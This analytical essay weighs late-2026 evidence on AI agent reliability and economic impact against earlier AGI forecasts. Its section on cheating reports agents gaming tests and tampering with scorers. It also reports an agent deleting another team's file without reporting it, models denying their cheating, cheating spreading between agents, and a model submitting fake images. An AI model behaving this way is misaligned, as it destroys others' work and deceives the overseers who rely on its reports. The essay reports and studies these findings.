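| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 to 14.5 hours | About 1 hour | 11 to 14 |
| Longest measured by April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 hours | At least 5 |

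The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 come from METR's original tasks, and the others come from its revised set. When the GPT-5 results came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the previous best 80% horizon had been 20 minutes.

These ratios are higher than they would be if models failed only through accumulated small mistakes. If each extra minute of a task carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but since GPT-4 it has been a fifth or less. Models must also fail some fairly short tasks because those tasks require something the models cannot do. That fits with GPT-5 failing every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon. Retrying does not help with these failures, but users can learn which tasks not to give the model.

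The 80% horizon rose from GPT-4's 37 seconds to three hours in 37 months. That is 8.2 doublings, or one every four and a half months, the same average rate as the 50% horizon over that period. AI reached three hours about eight months before most forecasters had expected. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track.

The 80% horizon has grown unevenly. In late 2025 it stayed at around half an hour while the 50% horizon jumped. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found may help explain this, because it ends at about half an hour. The 80% horizon then grew roughly sixfold by April 2026, which was real progress on the harder part of the scale.

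Even an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve fitted to Opus 4.6's original figures gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds, but the curve is unreliable that far from the data. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same.

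### Accuracy and consistency

Two agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks is easy to work with once its users know which ones. One that solves every task 60% of the time might fail tomorrow at a task it completed today. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. The Princeton team, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, borrowed its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers assess reliability separately from average performance.

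They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random. For consistency, they took each task's success rate *p* and averaged

(2*p* − 1)²

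over all the tasks. A task that an agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and one that it solves in three runs out of five scores only 0.04. The two agents described above would therefore score 1 and 0.04, although both have an accuracy of 60%.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models handled tool failures well but did worse when someone rephrased the request. Calibration, which is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, improved more. The newest models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

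An agent can be well calibrated overall and still be as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On GAIA, newer models were not noticeably better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. This ability matters more to an employer than the consistency score, because an agent that flagged its own failures would need much less supervision.

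Low consistency cannot last if accuracy keeps rising. By the team's formula, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs must have a consistency score of at least 0.64, and one that succeeds in 99% must have at least 0.96. Consistency can be lowest when accuracy is near 50%, so slow progress in that range does not show that reliability has reached a permanent limit.

The evidence is also narrow. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors, and tested each benchmark with a single harness. The newest models it tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are older than GPT-6 Astra. The study is good evidence that two years of gains in accuracy did not bring equal gains in reliability, but weaker evidence about this autumn's systems.

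### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI warned that the faster progress it found in programming and mathematics might not extend to work whose results are harder to check. If it does not, benchmark scores make AI look more reliable in ordinary jobs than it is.

In November, METR tested how reliable models are on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, the models designed evaluations that METR's researchers could not use, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, so testing models on such arguments has become part of how it examines new models.

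Models also made progress on these tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier clearly below it. Both results may be true because a design can be competent without being worth using. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said the field needed much more work to understand why. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so nobody can yet say whether judgment is improving as fast as coding.

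Agents' performance is similarly uneven in AI companies' internal records. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes.

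This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, because it comes from the companies with the most reason to present their agents well. But the benchmark side of the comparison was extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies and that some internal tasks may be impossible. A few impossible tasks would lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one, because the 80% horizon allows an agent to fail only one task in five.

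Epoch AI also tried AI on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held the AI to the standards they would expect of a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and on average met 65% of the requirements. The share of work that was ready to use could be lower, because a chart that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still need a person to redo it. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

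### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would pay for what an AI produces. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects were worth over $144,000 in total, and half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare each AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

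When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By June 2026 the record was 4.17%. According to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI called reliability the main bottleneck because agents could do parts of a project but rarely the whole. She did not expect rapid improvement.

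Scores improved rapidly the next month. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the July results as 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

Part of the gain came from the way the testers set up the agents. A second agent now played the client, checking the files against the brief and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. A sixfold rise in nine months is still much faster than Sehwag expected. But Fable 5 failed more than four in five projects, even though models can now prove famous theorems. Few tests show as clearly how much better models are at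 solving well-defined problems than at finishing a whole job.

The length of a project did not predict whether AI could complete it, although task length does predict this on METR's software tasks. The score therefore cannot be converted into a time horizon, and METR's trend is of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do most of these projects.

### Cheating on tasks

Agents can also fail through reward hacking, in which they find a shortcut that satisfies the test without doing the job. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models do this. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In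 one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
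| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Even low rates matter to a company that runs many agents. If each run carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 runs would be 55% at a rate of 0.8% and 98% at a rate of 4.1%. Ordinary work may prompt less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios, so these figures are not forecasts of what a business would see. The 80-fold range between models shows that developers can reduce cheating a great deal.

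Cheating also inflates benchmark scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on security exercises. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Firm instructions reduced the cheating substantially but did not end it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on some tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. METR checks for cheating before it publishes a time horizon, so its figures should be less inflated than automated scores that nobody reviews.

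### Whether checking can make up for failures

People are unreliable too, and organisations manage by having them check one another's work. An AI that makes mistakes could therefore be good enough if something else catches most of them. Rabanser and colleagues say coding assistants spread despite their faults because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works on its own.

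For full automation, AI would have to check the work too. The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence that it can, since the agent that played the client improved the work. But the testers also tried replacing their human evaluators with AI, which overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model. A checker with the same weaknesses as the worker will miss many of the same mistakes, so multiplying their error rates underestimates how many mistakes get through.

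Checking can also fail to stop bad work from spreading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents with no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Rejection was a weak deterrent, as 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Companies could hide rejected work from other agents, but the result is evidence against the idea that a large team of agents will correct itself as a human team does.

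Failures have become rarer, which is the better reply to the sceptics. The 80% horizon has lengthened about 290-fold since GPT-4, newer models break fewer rules in customer service, and the share of freelance projects that AI can complete has risen sixfold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents were taking on harder work and succeeding more often. It also reported that AI could now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judged the results.

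### Later dates or a different definition of AGI?

The forecasts updated in 2022 differed in how reliable they required AI to be. The weak AGI question requires one reliable skill, passing the Turing test, and its other criteria are mostly exam scores. Several clauses of the general AI question can each be met with a single good demonstration. Cotra's forecast required more reliability, because agents that automate most AI research must complete long projects, although researchers can rerun failed experiments. The surveys of AI researchers required the most, because a machine that does every task better than human workers must be at least as dependable as they are. These differences may explain some of the gap between Metaculus's dates and the researchers'.

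For the weak AGI question, then, unreliability is mostly a reason to expect less from AGI when it comes. For Cotra's forecast it is a reason for a later date, and the trend in time horizons gives a rough idea of how much later. If reliable performance lags behind the headline figure but grows at the same pace,

delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the gap).

The 50% horizon is 5.5 to 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, so with a doubling time of four and a half months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% means a delay of 11 to 16 months. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI adds just under two years. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% would add three to five years, if METR's curve held at that level of reliability. These delays are substantial, but each is smaller than the ten years by which Cotra had moved her median, and Metaculus users had moved theirs by more.

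The calculation fails if reliability on real work improves more slowly than benchmark scores, because the gap then widens every year. Naam reports that this happened inside OpenAI between June and October 2026, when the internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmarks implied. Four months at one company is not enough to establish a trend. When Cotra scored her predictions for 2026 in August, she also expected weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter most in real projects as large as planning a wedding.

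Starting from 12 minutes, the internal 80% horizon would reach an eight-hour workday in autumn 2028 if it doubled every four and a half months, or in autumn 2030 if it doubled every nine months. Either date is compatible with Cotra's median of 2040, but not with the AI Futures Project's expectation of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless Anthropic's agents are already far more reliable than OpenAI's.

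## How far AI has changed work and the economy

The other argument that forecasters overreacted is that AI has so far changed the economy very little. Companies that sell AI have found customers faster than almost anyone predicted, but national figures for output and employment show no clear break from earlier trends. This matters more for Cotra's forecast, which was about AI's effect on the world, than for the Metaculus forecasts, which were about a system passing certain tests.

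### How many people use AI, and how much

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that a year later it apparently had only 200 million, because the first users were people who try anything new. Adoption has since picked up, and more than a billion people now use AI of some kind.

In May 2026, 62% of people in the United States said they used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The figure comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's comparison of surveys, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* Nearly 90% of them used it every week, but only about a quarter used it every day. Two of the three surveys that ask about work show AI use at work still rising towards 50%, while the third shows a fall.

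The number of users overstates how much work AI does, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as someone who runs agents all day. The share of work tasks done with AI's help is a better measure. Todd reports that this share reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the 4% that most forecasters had expected, but people still did about 94% of work tasks without AI three years after ChatGPT's release. Todd forecasts that the share will reach 12% by 2027.

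In a survey of senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, on balance only 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years. In most of the countries, executives expected the share of firms using generative AI to fall. However, these answers concern only whether a firm uses AI at all, and firms that already use it could come to use far more.

Revenue reflects heavier use because heavy users pay more. By July 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Even the scenario *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

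The revenue is good evidence that AI does valuable work, because customers are unlikely to pay this much for something useless. But $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US output, and part of it comes from other countries. Revenue also doesn't measure how much more the customers produce. Some may be paying because they hope for a later benefit, or because their competitors are paying.

### Output, productivity and jobs

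The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* also follows twelve measures that should rise if AI were about to cause explosive growth. It fits a trend to each measure up to 2019 and simulates how the measure might have developed since if that trend had continued. An actual value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one higher than 80% counts as mild evidence. The paper finds no decisive evidence of a takeoff so far. Seven measures are neutral, including growth in total output and in output per hour of work. Three give mild evidence and two give strong evidence.

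Chance alone would put two or three of twelve measures above the 80% line. The two measures rated strong are the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of software and research in companies' assets. Both were rising long before ChatGPT, and the lab compares them with their 2010 levels instead of extending the old trend, so even a continuation of that trend would count as evidence of a takeoff. These two ratings are therefore weak evidence about AI.

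In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the lab, was more optimistic about productivity. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade, as Fortune (2026) reports. Government statisticians had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace, so it must have taken fewer workers than expected to produce that output. Brynjolfsson thinks companies spent the early years investing in AI and are now beginning to see the returns.

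One good year of productivity growth is weak evidence, because growth varies a lot from year to year and has many causes. The lab's tracker shows no break in productivity growth. In the same month Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said that AI's effect on productivity growth was still uncertain (Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*).

There is no sign of mass unemployment either. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work, and the labour force did shrink by a million over the year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. But the number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million, so the number in work fell by only about 100,000,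 out of some 165 million. AI investment is also creating some jobs, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 in November.

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with occupations in which it can do few. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. It comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

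Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap remains without technology firms, and it kept widening after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects in the US and the UK beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so something else may have started the decline. Even if AI explains the whole gap, workers aged 22 to 25 are too small a group for the effect to show clearly in total employment.

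### More code, but little more software

AI has advanced furthest in programming, so any large effect on output should appear there first. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

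AI coding tools came in three generations. Autocomplete finishes lines as the programmer types, interactive agents write code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return the result. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three. The increase was smaller at each later stage of the work.

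| Stage of production | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Users have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they checked, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise. A growing share of the apps had almost no users. These apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

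*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company, some of whom never took up AI. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared the change in developers' output after they took up AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI had raised the users' output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18 times, neither clearly different from no effect, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

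The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But He and colleagues treat the firm's gains as an upper bound because it paid for unlimited AI tools and had enthusiastic managers. They also could not measure the value of the extra code.

Other estimates of how much AI speeds up coding differ just as widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found a speedup factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 estimated a factor of 4 on average. Employees may well overrate a tool that their own company makes, and writing code faster does not necessarily mean finishing more software.

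### Why output lags behind ability

When one stage of a job speeds up, the slower stages limit the result. Demirer and colleagues estimate how strongly by asking how easily more AI-written code can substitute for the human work that follows it. Their answer is an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. For a single stage at which code and human work matter equally, this gives

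output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3),

with everything starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. The equal shares are a simplification, but the pattern holds for other shares too. Better coding models add almost nothing after a while, until AI also takes over some of the human work.

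Code review became a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The company eased the bottleneck by letting AI do more of the checking, which is safe only if the AI catches what people would have caught. Unreliable AI therefore delays the gains in two ways, because people have to check its work and can't safely leave that checking to AI.

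Companies also have to reorganise to benefit from AI. He and his colleagues note that the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms changed how people worked and taught them new skills. In their own study, AI raised output by 44% in software projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Most large companies depend on old software and procedures.

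Law and institutions can slow adoption even when the technology works. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Doctors face malpractice law and medical device rules, and the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

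### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, make a general argument from these delays. They think AI will change the world in the way that electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. They argue that a new ability must first become a product, then people must learn to use it, and then organisations and laws must adapt. Each of these steps can only happen so fast, and a better model provides only the new ability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades.

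On this view, we should expect rapid progress in AI alongside slow change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough would be no reason to abandon it. That makes their argument hard to test with the past year's evidence. They did commit to one prediction, that the world of 2027 will look much like the world of 2025.

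They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like. They think his predictions about the technology were strikingly accurate, but that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has acknowledged.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, described the same gap in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. In 2025, many forecasters moved their AGI dates later, and 80,000 Hours lists this gap as one of the reasons.

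Patel rejects slow adoption as the explanation. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that a skilled immigrant can start contributing to an economy at once. An AI as capable as a person should be even easier to hire, in his view, because it could read all of a company's documents in minutes and the company could test one copy before using a thousand. He concludes that today's models lack something, above all the ability to learn on the job. For example, a biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a particular kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. But Patel argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that training a model for each small task in each workplace would cost too much.

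If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the economic effects are weak because new technology spreads slowly, and AGI could arrive long before it appears in the statistics. If Patel is right, the effects are weak because the models are further from human ability than their test scores imply, which is a reason to expect AGI later.

There is evidence for both explanations. Programmers have adopted AI eagerly but release only 30% more software, which fits the idea of bottlenecks in human work. The Remote Labor Index removes most of those bottlenecks, because a freelance project involves no regulator and no company to reorganise. The best agent still failed more than four in five of its projects in July 2026, which supports Patel. However, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than he expected. In December 2025 he thought models would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and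 two companies were already at $100 billion seven months later.

### Whether adoption is slow

People who defend the 2022 updates reply that AI is spreading quickly by historical standards. Demirer and colleagues list the speed of its spread among the things that distinguish generative AI from earlier technologies. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, most Americans said they used such tools. Customers also don't need new power lines or factories to use AI, and a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready.

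Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people don't necessarily use a model once it is available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first included reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. They also object to the popular chart that compares ChatGPT's first two months with those of Netflix and Facebook, because Netflix charged for its service and Facebook was of little use until a person's friends had joined. They accept that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster.

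Both sides are partly right. AI has reached many people very fast, but they use it for only a small part of their work. The share of work done with AI matters more for the economy, and it too has grown faster than forecasters expected. Even if it rises from 5.7% to about 12% by 2027, as Todd predicts, people will still do most of their work without AI.

The other reply is that a forecast about AI's abilities can be right even if the economy has not yet changed much. A forecaster who said that AI would match people at most intellectual tasks by 2040 made no prediction about GDP in 2026. Growth follows a new technology, sometimes by decades, and it can even slow at first while companies pay to reorganise.

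### Which forecasts the economic evidence tests

Cotra's forecast of transformative AI is the one that depends most on economic growth. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, she made her definition precise. TAI would make growth ten times as fast, so that the economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. In yearly terms,

2^(1/25) − 1 = 2.8% and 2^(1/2.5) − 1 = 32%,

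so AI would have to add about 29 percentage points to annual growth. Brynjolfsson's estimate of US productivity growth in 2025 was 1.3 points above the average of the past decade. Even if AI caused all of that, and the same were true worldwide, it would be less than 5% of what the definition requires.

AI is therefore nowhere near meeting Cotra's definition, but this is only weak evidence against a median of 2040, because a small effect can grow quickly. The table shows when AI's contribution would reach 29 points if it doubled at a steady rate, starting from either the full 1.3 points in 2025 or a tenth of them.

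| AI's contribution to growth doubles every | If AI caused all of the 2025 increase | If AI caused a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Year | About 2030 | About 2033 |
| Two years | About 2034 | About 2041 |
| Three years | About 2039 | About 2048 |

Nobody has measured this doubling rate, and the formula for programmers' output is a reason to doubt that it would stay steady. Gains may level off until AI can do the remaining human work, and then rise suddenly. The table shows that today's small effect doesn't prove 2040 is too early. If growth still looked ordinary in the early 2030s, that would be much stronger evidence for that conclusion.

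Cotra's date marks when training a transformative model becomes affordable, not when growth speeds up, so a few years of slow adoption would not make her forecast wrong. Slow adoption would make the forecast harder to check, because no one could be sure that a model was transformative until its effects appeared in the economy.

The same economic facts bear quite differently on the other forecasts.

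| Forecast | What would fulfil it | What the economic evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | One system passes four tests | Nothing |
| Metaculus, general AI question | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | Nothing |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, whether or not anyone adopts them | Slow adoption does not count against it |
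| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | A commercial system outperforms most professionals at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Companies' hiring suggests that no such system exists yet |
| Cotra | Growth becomes ten times as fast | Far from met, but only weak evidence against 2040 |
| Barnett | World output grows by more than 30% in a year, or something equally significant happens | Far from met, but only weak evidence against 2047 |

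The resolution criteria for the two Metaculus questions don't include growth, jobs or revenue, and both questions would resolve the same way even if no company used the qualifying system. So neither ordinary GDP figures nor $100 billion in revenue is evidence for or against a 2028 date for weak AGI.

The economy gives at least some evidence about whether AI has reached AGI in the broader sense. Patel's argument implies that if a system could do most intellectual work as well and as cheaply as people, companies would be buying far more of it and hiring far fewer office workers. They are not, so such a system has probably not reached the market. That fits the 2022 forecasts, which mostly put this broader AGI in the 2030s or later. The Metaculus forecast of weak AGI in 2028 could still be right even if unemployment is 4% that year.
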